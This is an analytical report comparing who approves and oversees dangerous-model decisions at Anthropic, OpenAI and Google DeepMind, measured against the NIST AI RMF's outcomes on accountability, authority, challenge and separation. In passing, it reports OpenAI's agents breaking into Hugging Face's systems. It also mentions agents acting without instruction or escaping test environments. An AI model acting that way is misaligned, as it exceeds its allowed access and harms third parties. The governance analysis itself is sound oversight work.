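# Who decides and who oversees: safety officers, advisory groups and boards at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind measured against the NIST AI RMF

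## The NIST framework, the companies' safety frameworks and the people who decide

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build Claude, the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Gemini, which are among the most capable artificial intelligence models. Each company has published a policy on the severe harm such models could do, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks. These policies give particular people and committees a part in deciding what happens to a dangerous model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, has published guidance on how any organisation that works with AI should arrange responsibility for its risks. Readers can use that guidance to ask who makes the decision at each company, who checks it, and whether the person checking works for the person deciding.

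Anthropic's chief executive is partly responsible for such decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including whether a developer is willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

### NIST and the AI RMF

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods, standards and guidance. It is not a regulator and cannot fine an AI company or forbid it to release a model. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write a resource for managing AI risk. NIST released the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023, after a formal request for information, three workshops and two public drafts. The framework's purpose, according to *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*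 (2023), is to help organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI to manage the risks and make their systems trustworthy.

The working part of the document is the Core, a list of 72 outcomes that an organisation should be able to demonstrate. NIST calls these outcomes subcategories, numbers them (GOVERN 2.1, for example) and sorts them under four functions. Govern matters most to the question of who decides. It covers an organisation's policies, roles, lines of accountability and culture. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), it also runs through the other three functions and makes them possible.

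Map is the work of understanding a system in its setting: what it is for, who will use it, what could go wrong and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. The organisation should then know enough to make a first "go/no-go" decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system.

The Measure function covers testing before release and while the system is in use. NIST says independent review can make tests more effective and reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest.

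Under the Manage function, an organisation uses what it has learned to rank the risks, spend money and staff time on them, plan for incidents, and decide whether development or deployment should proceed.

A developer that suspects its next model will be good at hacking would use Map to set out who might misuse the model and against what targets. It would use Measure to test how well the model breaks into computer systems, and Manage to add protections, delay the model or drop it. Under Govern, it should already have decided who chooses among these options, on whose advice, and who is accountable for the choice. Otherwise, sound test results can go to someone with no power to act on them.

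NIST also publishes a Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for each subcategory, and profiles that adapt the framework to a particular use. *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), NIST's running overview of the project, lists a profile on generative AI from July 2024 and a concept note from April 2026 for one on critical infrastructure. The agency is now revising the framework itself. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction affects the subcategories about diverse teams but does not obviously affect those about roles and leadership. The 2023 text is therefore still a reasonable standard for roles and leadership, though the revision may change those subcategories too.

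### Capability thresholds and safeguards

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Usually, the company picks a dangerous ability and sets a capability threshold, the level at which that ability would make severe harm likely enough to worry about. It then commits in advance to the safeguards it must have in place once a model reaches the threshold. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of the model's behavior, and security that stops thieves from copying the model.

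OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at Critical could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during its development.

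OpenAI first placed a model at Critical on 1 September 2026. *Path to Astra* concludes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Anthropic started from a similar idea. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recounts how the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) paired capability levels with required protections, which the company named AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. It kept this design through version 2.2 and rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. Anthropic now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety goals, and Risk Reports, which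 assess the combined danger from its models. In version 3.1 it clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. The value of that freedom depends on whether the people who hold it are willing to use it, which is one reason to look at who they are.

Google DeepMind uses the term Critical Capability Levels for the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework.

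Anthropic was the first of the three companies to publish a safety framework. Anthropic (2023) gives 19 September 2023 as the effective date of version 1.0, eight months after NIST released the AI RMF. OpenAI followed that December with a framework it labelled a beta, and Google DeepMind published its own the next spring.

| Company | Framework | First published | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
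| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the company's fifth version in under five months. OpenAI has gone longer without a new version, but on 18 August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that it was rewriting its framework. In the July breach, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks after that report, OpenAI still cited its 2025 framework when it classified Astra.

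### The decisions at stake

A developer with a dangerous model must first decide whether to continue training it. No customer has access yet, so any harm would come from the model itself or from someone who steals it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a research stage in which the company trains and tests models inside sandboxes, computing environments cut off from the internet. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI also reports that it has paused internal training when it needed more time to meet its own standards.

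The next stage is internal deployment, in which employees use the model for practical work such as writing software. Outsiders may never hear of it. A model at this stage can have access to the developer's own code and tools, so the Hugging Face breach has made internal deployment a more pressing concern than it was when the first frameworks appeared. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, describes the review a model undergoes before internal deployment.

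OpenAI wrote its High threshold for release decisions, which are the ones the public sees. It can also decide to hold a model back, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of one that it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The remaining decision is to accept residual risk, the risk left after the developer has applied its safeguards. NIST defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks" and lists accepting a risk among the possible responses, along with mitigating, transferring and avoiding it. A company accepts residual risk as part of its decisions to train, use and release a model. This can happen without anyone noticing, because a company that releases a model has accepted the remaining risk whether or not a named person agreed to it.

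OpenAI does make the step explicit. An internal group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its safeguards at a more protective level. People at OpenAI would have to judge whether each condition is met while the company is losing ground to a rival. Anthropic's current policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

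### The people and bodies

Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned public share sale, also lists him as a co-founder. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is responsible for putting Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) into practice. An earlier edition of the policy committed the company to maintaining this position. The chief executive and the RSO approve the Risk Reports.

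Anthropic (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, with trustees who are independent of management and investors and hold no equity. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. The board has its own safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the committee's two current members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

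At OpenAI, the framework assigns the final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates. The internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence on risk and makes recommendations to him. OpenAI describes its members as safety leaders from different parts of the company. The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, oversees safety decisions through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

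Google DeepMind's chief executive reports to the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Internal councils, including the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council, review models and the plans for making them safe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Above the councils and executives, Alphabet's board, which shareholders elect, oversees the whole group, including its search advertising and cloud computing businesses.

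### What the comparison can test

These roles can be judged by whether they provide the accountability, documented authority, challenge and separation that NIST describes. Accountability means that an identified person or body makes the decision and must answer for it. Documented authority is a written statement of what a role may decide, block, change or demand. Effective challenge comes from critics with the incentives, competence and influence to change a decision. Separation means that one group builds a system and another, with a different reporting line, checks it. A company can have some of these and lack others. For example, a safety officer may have clear written duties but report to the person whose launch he or she is reviewing.

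NIST wrote the AI RMF for voluntary use by organisations of every size and sector, from hospitals that buy diagnostic tools to developers such as OpenAI. The suggested actions are not a checklist, and organisations may choose which categories to apply. A company therefore breaks no rule by departing from the framework, and the comparison here is about how closely each company's arrangements match it, not legal compliance.

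Legal duties come from laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, rather than from the NIST framework. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for all three laws.

The AI RMF is general, which limits its use as a test in two ways. First, it covers matters that the companies' frameworks leave out, such as privacy, fairness and the rights of third parties, and a policy about catastrophic harm need not address these. Second, some of its wording is undemanding. A company could meet parts of it on paper by naming its chief executive as the person responsible, even if no one had the power to stop them.

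NIST has since published guidance specifically for frontier developers. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, issued in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for what most people call AI.) These practices are also voluntary, and they concern incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take.

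They do cover the decision to train. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the advice as doing a structured risk assessment first, and starting or resuming training, evaluation or deployment only when leadership is satisfied. How easily leadership is satisfied depends on who advises it and whether anyone else can refuse.

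## What NIST expects of roles, authority and oversight

NIST gives a lot of guidance on who should be responsible for AI risk and who should check the work. It words some of this guidance as results that an organisation should achieve and some as suggestions, which a company can ignore and still achieve the results.

### How strong each statement is

NIST states its expectations most strongly in the subcategories of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Each one describes a result achieved by an organisation that manages AI risk well, such as having written down who does what. NIST wanted the framework to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", so the subcategories leave the method to the organisation.

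In the same document's explanatory text, figures and appendices, NIST also calls one arrangement a "best practice" and describes how another would "ideally" work. An organisation could achieve all 72 outcomes without adopting either.

The Playbook is weaker still. Each entry has an explanation, suggested actions, questions whose answers an organisation can document, and references. NIST calls the contents "suggested tactical actions". Some explanations report what certain organisations do without suggesting that others copy them.

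A developer whose testers report to the executive in charge of building its models has not taken an action that the Playbook suggests. It can still achieve the related outcome, MEASURE 1.3, if the testers did not build the model they are testing.

| Expectation | Passage | What NIST describes | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | GOVERN 2.3 | Executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk | Outcome |
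| Accountability | MANAGE 1.1 | The organisation determines whether development or deployment should proceed | Outcome |
| Documented authority | GOVERN 1.4 | Transparent policies and controls establish the risk management process | Outcome |
| Documented authority | GOVERN 2.1 | Written roles, responsibilities and lines of communication are clear to staff | Outcome |
| Documented authority | GOVERN 4.2 | Teams document risks and impacts and communicate about the impacts | Outcome |
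| Challenge | GOVERN 4.1 | Policies foster critical thinking and a safety-first mindset | Outcome |
| Challenge | Playbook, GOVERN 4.1 | Policies promote effective challenge of design and deployment decisions | Suggested action |
| Separation | MEASURE 1.3 | People who did not build the system take part in assessing it | Outcome |
| Separation | Note to the AI actors figure | Some people build and use models, and others verify and validate them | Best practice |
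| Separation | Playbook, GOVERN 2.1 | Development and testing have separate management | Suggested action |

### Accountability

GOVERN 2 calls for structures that leave the appropriate teams and individuals "empowered, responsible, and trained" to manage AI risks. Under GOVERN 2.3, executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks associated with AI system development and deployment". That wording covers the decision to continue training a model as well as the decision to release it.

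Executives can take responsibility for a decision without making it themselves, so a chief executive who personally approves each release would fit GOVERN 2.3, as would one who lets a committee decide and takes responsibility for the result. "Executive leadership" could also mean one person or a dozen.

NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook chapter on that function, comes closer to identifying someone in its entry on GOVERN 2.3. According to the entry, accountability ensures that "a specific team and individual" is responsible for AI risk management efforts. But this responsibility is for running the risk work, so a company could satisfy it with a head of risk who has no part in deciding whether to release a model.

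GOVERN 2.3 also does not specify whom the executives answer to. Elsewhere, NIST writes that accountability "presupposes transparency", and that developers should consider adjusting both in proportion when the consequences are severe. The Playbook suggests defining internal and external chains of accountability so that people can escalate concerns. An external chain might lead to an auditor or a regulator, though NIST gives no example.

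Under MANAGE 1.1, "a determination is made" as to whether the system achieves its purposes and whether its development or deployment should proceed, but the text does not specify who makes it. NIST's *Manage*, the matching Playbook chapter, lists five suggested actions for this outcome. All five concern the substance of the decision, such as weighing risks against benefits and using test results, and none identifies an approver. One can conclude from MANAGE 1.1 and GOVERN 2.3 together that the organisation must make the decision and its executives must take responsibility for it, but NIST does not make this connection itself.

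The framework's strongest statement on stopping is in its discussion of risk priorities, outside the Core. NIST says that when a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Its examples of unacceptable risk include the presence of catastrophic risks, which the companies' safety frameworks address.

The limit this passage places on a developer depends on who judges the risk. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. According to the Playbook, the organisation's leadership sets it. So the executives who should stop when the risk is unacceptable also have a large say in when it becomes unacceptable. They could hardly call a catastrophic risk tolerable and still claim to follow NIST, but they could conclude that their safeguards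 manage the risk sufficiently. NIST does not say who should check that conclusion.

NIST asks even less about accepting residual risk. MANAGE 1.4 covers documenting the residual risks to organisations that acquire a system and to its end users. That may exclude others who are harmed, such as a hospital that loses its computers in an attack planned with a model's help. NIST suggests recording which risks an organisation has accepted, transferred or only minimally mitigated, and documenting its procedures for accepting risk, but it does not suggest recording who accepted each risk.

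### Documented authority

Under GOVERN 2.1, an organisation documents its "roles and responsibilities and lines of communication" for AI risk and makes them clear to individuals and teams throughout the organisation. The word "authority" does not appear there or in any of the other 71 subcategories. A company could document a role and a responsibility by writing that its safety officer reviews every model before release, but staff would still not know whether the officer could delay a release.

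The heading of GOVERN 2 calls for "empowered" teams and individuals, and it is hard to see how someone could use a power that nobody has defined. It is therefore fair to read the category as a whole as calling for documented authority, though the wording of GOVERN 2.1 does not go that far.

In the Playbook, NIST also suggests that organisations document the "delegation of authorities" to the people who design, develop, deploy, assess and monitor a system. It lists twelve kinds of position whose roles a policy should define. The list begins with boards of directors or advisory committees, then senior management and audit, and includes testing and oversight functions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would belong with the advisory committees, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer with senior management or oversight. In another entry, NIST warns that unclear responsibilities and chains of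 command will limit how well risk management works.

The Govern chapter comes closest to asking whether someone can say no in its entry on retiring old systems (GOVERN 1.7). The question there concerns the person who receives a complaint that an AI system no longer meets ethical standards: "Do they have authority to modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI?" Organisations can choose whether to document an answer, and "no" is acceptable. The question applies to systems already in use, so it does not cover models in training.

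Under GOVERN 1.4, an organisation establishes its risk management process and the outcomes of that process through "transparent policies, procedures, and other controls". The Playbook suggests documenting, for example, contact details for the people involved, the business justification, the alternatives considered and the test results. It also suggests identifying who is responsible for judging whether the process works and for correcting it. A company could do all this without specifying what happens when its safety and product staff disagree.

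Under GOVERN 4.2, teams document the risks and potential impacts of the technology they build or use, and communicate about the impacts more broadly. The Playbook recommends impact assessments, which can inform a "go/no-go" decision and may also consider conflicts of interest or undue influence involving the team under assessment. Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards serve a similar purpose for severe risks.

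None of these outcomes clearly requires publication. GOVERN 2.1 calls for roles to be clear to people inside the organisation, which an internal manual could achieve. GOVERN 1.4 uses the word "transparent" without specifying to whom. NIST suggests policies on public disclosure of impact assessments, audits and test results, but as an action rather than an outcome. An outsider can use a published framework to show that a company has documented a power. The lack of a published statement is weaker evidence that the company has not documented one, because it may have done so privately, although laws such as California's SB 53 now require large developers to publish their frameworks.

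### Challenge

GOVERN 4.1 describes policies and practices that foster "a critical thinking and safety-first mindset" in the design, development, deployment and use of AI. Because this outcome is about culture, a company could point to a training course, a statement of values or a habit of open debate in meetings, and an outsider would struggle to show that it had fallen short. The outcome does not give employees the right to object to a particular decision or oblige anyone to answer an objection.

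In the Playbook entry, NIST reports that organisations in some industries have three or more "lines of defense", in which separate teams are accountable for areas such as development, risk management and auditing. It says this may be impractical for smaller organisations, whose leaders can build a strong risk culture by other means, such as effective challenge.

NIST describes effective challenge as a practice in which experts question the main choices about how to design and build a system, and have "the authority and stature" to change them. The references in NIST's entry on the term include the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk for banks, under which effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence.

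The suggested action that follows is looser than the explanation. NIST recommends policies that promote effective challenge through mechanisms such as the three lines of defence, model audits "or red-teaming". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and NIST says external experts or staff independent of the system's own team should do it. But a red team challenges the model, and may have no say in what executives do with its findings. If it shows that a filter fails to block requests for help with a cyberattack, the company can still release the model. A developer with a red team therefore has one of the mechanisms NIST lists, but may have nobody who can contest a release.

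NIST also recommends whistleblower protections for insiders who report serious problems, and staff feedback "without fear of reprisal". It suggests that organisations involve their legal, compliance and risk functions from the start of design. Early involvement matters because a reviewer who joins in the week of the launch has little chance of changing anything.

The GOVERN 5.1 outcome covers policies and practices for collecting, considering, prioritising and integrating feedback from people outside the team that developed or deployed the system. The organisation still decides which feedback to act on.

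### Separation

NIST's framework includes a figure of AI actors, the people who work on or with an AI system at each stage of its life. In the caption, NIST describes those who build and use models as "separated as a best practice" from those who verify and validate them. Validation, in a definition NIST borrows from the International Organization for Standardization, means confirming with objective evidence that something meets the requirements for its intended use. This is the framework's clearest statement that these roles should be separate, but a caption carries less weight than a subcategory.

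An appendix adds that the people who verify and validate a system are "ideally" distinct from those who test and evaluate it. For example, a frontier model developer might have one team measure how well a model finds security flaws and another judge whether the measurements support the company's claim that the model is below its threshold.

Under NIST's MEASURE 1.3 outcome, regular assessments involve independent assessors, in-house experts who were not "front-line developers" of the system, or both. Because either group is enough, a company can use only its own employees, including people who built the previous model. It could probably choose the developers' manager too. The assessors need only be "involved", so a company could meet this part of the outcome even if nobody acts on their report. NIST adds that the organisation should consult outside experts, users and affected communities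 as necessary, according to its own risk tolerance.

The suggested actions for this outcome are stricter. NIST's *Measure*, another Playbook chapter, recommends separate testing teams that can make independent decisions and correct a system's course. It also recommends assessing the "independence and stature" of testing and oversight staff, to make sure they have the independence and resources they need, and examining whether the testing process gives people an incentive to find risks. To judge any of this, an outsider would need to know who sets the testers' budgets, pay and promotions, which GOVERN 2.1 does not require a company to disclose.

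Under GOVERN 2.1, NIST's Playbook describes some structures in which testers are independent of developers and report through risk management functions or directly to executives. This may counter groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy, and make testers harder to bypass or ignore. The Playbook suggests policies that separate the management of development from the management of testing. It also suggests preventing conflicts of interest and counteracting "confirmation bias and market incentives".

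This advice separates building a model from checking it, but NIST does not suggest separating either job from the decision to release. In its example, testers report directly to executives, who may also run development and answer for revenue. A developer could therefore follow the Playbook closely and still have its builders and testers report to the same chief executive, who wants to release the model before a rival releases its own.

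A company can achieve MEASURE 1.3 through internal review alone, but the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, concludes that self-assessments are "unlikely to be sufficient", because companies may go easier on themselves than outsiders would and because independent evaluation has proved necessary in other fields. NTIA accepts that internal evaluations are currently more mature and robust than independent ones, which makes them appropriate for many organisations. It also accepts that pressure to open up to outsiders can discourage a company from examining itself rigorously.

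### Human oversight of AI systems

GOVERN 3.2 covers policies and procedures that define and differentiate roles and responsibilities "for human-AI configurations and oversight of AI systems". Someone searching the Core for "oversight" might take this as a statement about corporate oversight by boards and safety committees.

A human-AI configuration is an arrangement of people and AI systems working together. The Playbook describes configurations in which an organisation explicitly treats an AI system as a member of a mainly human team. According to NIST, an AI system may make decisions on its own, defer to a human expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. Some systems, such as a model that improves video compression, may need no human oversight. GOVERN 3.2 is about settling these arrangements in advance, so that whoever oversees a system knows it is their job and what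 they may do about a bad output.

The suggested actions confirm this reading. They include proficiency standards and training for people who operate or oversee AI systems, and procedures for tracking risks that arise when people and AI work together. GOVERN 3.2 covers a doctor checking a diagnostic tool's suggestions. It also covers an engineer supervising an AI agent as it edits a company's code, including OpenAI's monitoring of its internal deployments. It does not cover a director trying to find out whether the chief executive overruled the safety team.

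GOVERN 3.2 is easy to misread as covering oversight of a company's executives, because its Playbook entry refers to human roles in "AI system oversight and governance". A developer with careful rules on how employees supervise its agents could therefore cite GOVERN 3.2 as evidence of strong oversight, even if no one oversees its executives.

### Boards and designated officers

In an appendix, NIST lists the board of directors, senior leadership and organisational management as the key actors in AI governance, though no subcategory mentions boards. These actors hold management, fiduciary and legal authority over the organisation. "Fiduciary" refers to the duty to act in someone else's interests, as directors do for a company.

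The Playbook entry on GOVERN 2.3 is more specific. NIST says that organisations "can establish board committees" for AI risk management and oversight, and can integrate that work into their wider risk management. One of the documentation questions is whether the board or senior management sponsored, supported and participated in AI governance. Neither passage covers how many committee members should be independent of management, what information they should receive, or whether they should be able to reverse a decision, so a committee that meets once a year to hear a presentation would be consistent with both.

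According to the same entry, some organisations give a designated officer authority and resources, including staff and a budget. This officer "ensures adequate performance of the institution's AI portfolio", which NIST illustrates with predictive modelling and machine learning. The description fits a bank's head of model risk better than someone guarding against catastrophic misuse. NIST describes the role without suggesting that organisations create it, so a company without such an officer has not ignored a suggestion. Anthropic goes beyond NIST by having a Responsible Scaling Officer.

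The authority, staff and budget may be the more useful part of the description, since a title alone would not give an officer any of them. NIST's suggested actions include supporting "competent risk management executives" and delegating power, resources and authorisation to each appropriate level of management.

### What NIST leaves open

The NIST Playbook suggests policies for the "approval, conditional approval, and disapproval" of an AI system's design, implementation and deployment. NIST does not say who must make these decisions, so an organisation that follows the suggestion could give the authority to refuse a dangerous model to its chief executive, a committee or the head of the product team.

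NIST also sets no minimum level of independence beyond MEASURE 1.3, which rules out relying only on the people who built the system. The Playbook refers to "required levels of independence" without specifying them.

The framework also does not require anyone to have a veto. The nearest outcome is MANAGE 2.4, under which an organisation assigns responsibility for superseding, disengaging or deactivating systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". This would cover an agent that breaks out of its test environment, but it is harder to apply to a model that works as its developer intended and is dangerous because it works so well. MANAGE 2.4 also lets the organisation give this responsibility to its chief executive.

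These gaps are reasonable because NIST wrote for companies as different as OpenAI and a ten-person firm that sells scheduling software. A rule that suited OpenAI might be unworkable at the smaller company, where the person who approves the product may well have built it.

The reason is weaker for frontier developers. NIST says the highest risks call for the "most thorough risk management process", and its allowance on lines of defence is for smaller organisations. None of the three companies is small, and their own frameworks are about catastrophic harm. It is reasonable to expect them to follow the best-practice note and the suggested actions on separation and challenge, as well as achieve the outcomes. This is an inference from NIST's emphasis on proportion, and a company could reply that NIST lets every user choose the parts that suit it. A developer whose testers report to the head of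 development can fairly be criticised for ignoring advice suited to its level of risk, though it may still have achieved every outcome.

### The revision and claims of alignment

The wording of all these passages may change. In August 2026 NIST's website still carried a notice that it was revising the AI RMF. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after that, so the Playbook's suggestions may be out of date for a time.

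The White House's instruction to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion directly affects GOVERN 3, whose heading covers those subjects. NIST may therefore have to move or renumber GOVERN 3.2, which falls under that heading but deals with human-AI configurations.

The framework may also be renamed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. NIST would number a minor revision 1.1 and a major one 2.0. Separately from the current revision, NIST expects to review the framework by 2028, with formal input from the AI community.

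The October 2026 practices on agent incidents contain steps more specific than anything in the Govern function. According to ExecutiveGov, these include confirming that a developer has contained its agents before they resume work, and notifying the government. The practices do not specify who approves a model.

A company's claim to align with the AI RMF is hard to check because the framework has no pass mark or certification procedure. NIST encourages users to evaluate periodically whether the framework has improved their risk management, and leaves its own evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work. If Anthropic, OpenAI or Google publishes a self-assessment, the company has chosen both which outcomes to include and how to judge itself against them.

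NIST's profiles would make a claim to follow the framework easier to test. An organisation can write a Current Profile, which describes how it manages AI risk now, and a Target Profile, which describes the outcomes it wants, then compare the two to find gaps. NIST prescribes no template, but in its Current Profile a developer could cite the document that sets out its safety officer's powers under GOVERN 2.1. Under MEASURE 1.3 it could identify the assessors and say whether they had worked on the model. Without that detail, a company could base its claim on the safety-first mindset in GOVERN 4.1 and leave out MEASURE 1.3.

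## Who approves a model, and who answers for the decision

Many people take part in a decision to release a dangerous model. Testers measure what the model can do, and engineers build filters meant to prevent misuse. Advisers read the results and recommend what to do. An approver gives or withholds consent, and the model should not go further without it. Someone also has to answer for the decision by explaining it to a board, a regulator or the public and bearing the consequences if it was wrong.

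The person who approves a model usually also answers for the decision, but not always. A committee can approve a release that nobody answers for, because each member can point to the others. A tester should answer for the quality of the tests but not for the release. If she accurately reports that a model can help someone make a pathogen and her chief executive releases it anyway, he should answer for that decision.

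The companies use the word "responsible" for several of these parts, so a reader learns little from a role's title without knowing what the person can do. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is responsible for assessing safeguards and OpenAI Leadership is responsible for final decisions, but only Leadership approves a deployment.

### Risk Reports and single releases at Anthropic

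Anthropic's main decision procedure is for approving a Risk Report. The company's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. Anthropic then collects comments from other staff, who look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually asks outside experts as well. The drafters may revise the report in response, but the policy does not require them to.

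The report and the internal comments on it then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. They promptly send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). When the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with other developers' models, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

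Each report covers the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and the overall level of risk. Anthropic must also say whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. The chief executive and the RSO therefore accept the residual risk when they approve the report, although the policy does not put it that way.

The RSO's part goes beyond Risk Reports. Anthropic lists six duties and says the job is not limited to them:

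1. proposing updates to the policy as needed;
2. approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments;
3. reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
4. overseeing the implementation of the policy, including the allocation of enough resources;
5. receiving and addressing reports that the company may have broken the policy;
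6. making judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.

The duty to approve model decisions is the only one of these that gives the RSO a direct say over a particular model. It covers only "relevant" decisions, and Anthropic does not define the word. The duty to interpret the policy matters nearly as much, because many of the policy's requirements depend on a judgement, such as whether a new model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones.

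The timing of Risk Reports makes it harder to tell who approves a release. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months and says it will not publish one with each new model. Each report covers all publicly available models as of a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication, and the riskiest of the models that only employees use. When the chief executive and the RSO approve a report, they are approving a periodic assessment and the plans that follow from it.

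Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 March and releases a new model on 15 April. The next report is due between 1 June and 1 September, so the public would have been using the model for between seven weeks and four and a half months before the two approvers signed off an assessment that covers it. If Anthropic released a model just after the coverage date of one report, the wait for the next could be about seven months.

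Off-cycle analyses fill part of this gap. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. These risks are chemical and biological weapons, models that sabotage high-stakes work, and the automation of research. For a model in internal use, the company has 30 days to publish after determining that the sabotage or research risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed, so employees could use the model for weeks before the analysis appears. The next Risk Report must also review how the company decided to deploy the model internally and whether that decision still seems reasonable.

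Anthropic's policy sets out steps for Risk Reports that end in joint approval by the chief executive and the RSO, but it does not expressly extend those steps to off-cycle analyses. For a release between reports, the policy clearly identifies only the RSO as an approver, through the duty to approve relevant deployment decisions. The chief executive may well approve every major release too, and the plans he and the RSO approve with a Risk Report could include a model due the following month. However, the policy does not make clear whether he has to approve each release.

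### Reports, recommendations and the final decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's procedure applies when it deploys a model rather than on a fixed schedule. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model it plans to release, and agents that only its employees use if they substantially extend what AI can do. The framework also applies when OpenAI changes how it offers an existing model, for example by letting customers retrain it, if the earlier reports no longer apply after the change. In doubtful cases, the SAG decides whether the framework applies.

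Before a deployment, staff run automated tests that serve as proxies for the dangerous ability. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would indicate a model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results, and any context needed to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The SAG can determine that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores are below the preset levels, it can conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by an outside evaluator. The SAG considers all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, so a high score alone does not determine whether the model has crossed the threshold.

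A Safeguards Report covers the protections. In it, staff set out the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm and match each one to particular safeguards. They also report how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and any notable limits to the information. The SAG reads this alongside the Capabilities Report and considers the risk that other developers' models already pose. It then has three options:

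- It can say it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and recommend deployment.
- It can ask for further evaluation of the safeguards.
- It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend different deployment conditions or better safeguards.

The list does not include a plain recommendation not to release the model. A finding that the safeguards are insufficient has the same effect for a time, but under the framework the SAG should also offer a way forward. OpenAI says the group will strive to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A company understandably wants constructive advisers, but this wording steers them towards attaching conditions to a launch when the better advice may be to cancel it.

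All the recommendations go to OpenAI Leadership, which makes the final decisions, including whether to deploy and whether to accept any residual risk. Of the three companies, only OpenAI explicitly states who accepts that risk.

Leadership can also decide without the SAG. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying its advice. This makes sense if a new danger calls for an answer within hours, but the framework does not limit the power to emergencies, so Leadership could also use it to release a model before the SAG has finished its review.

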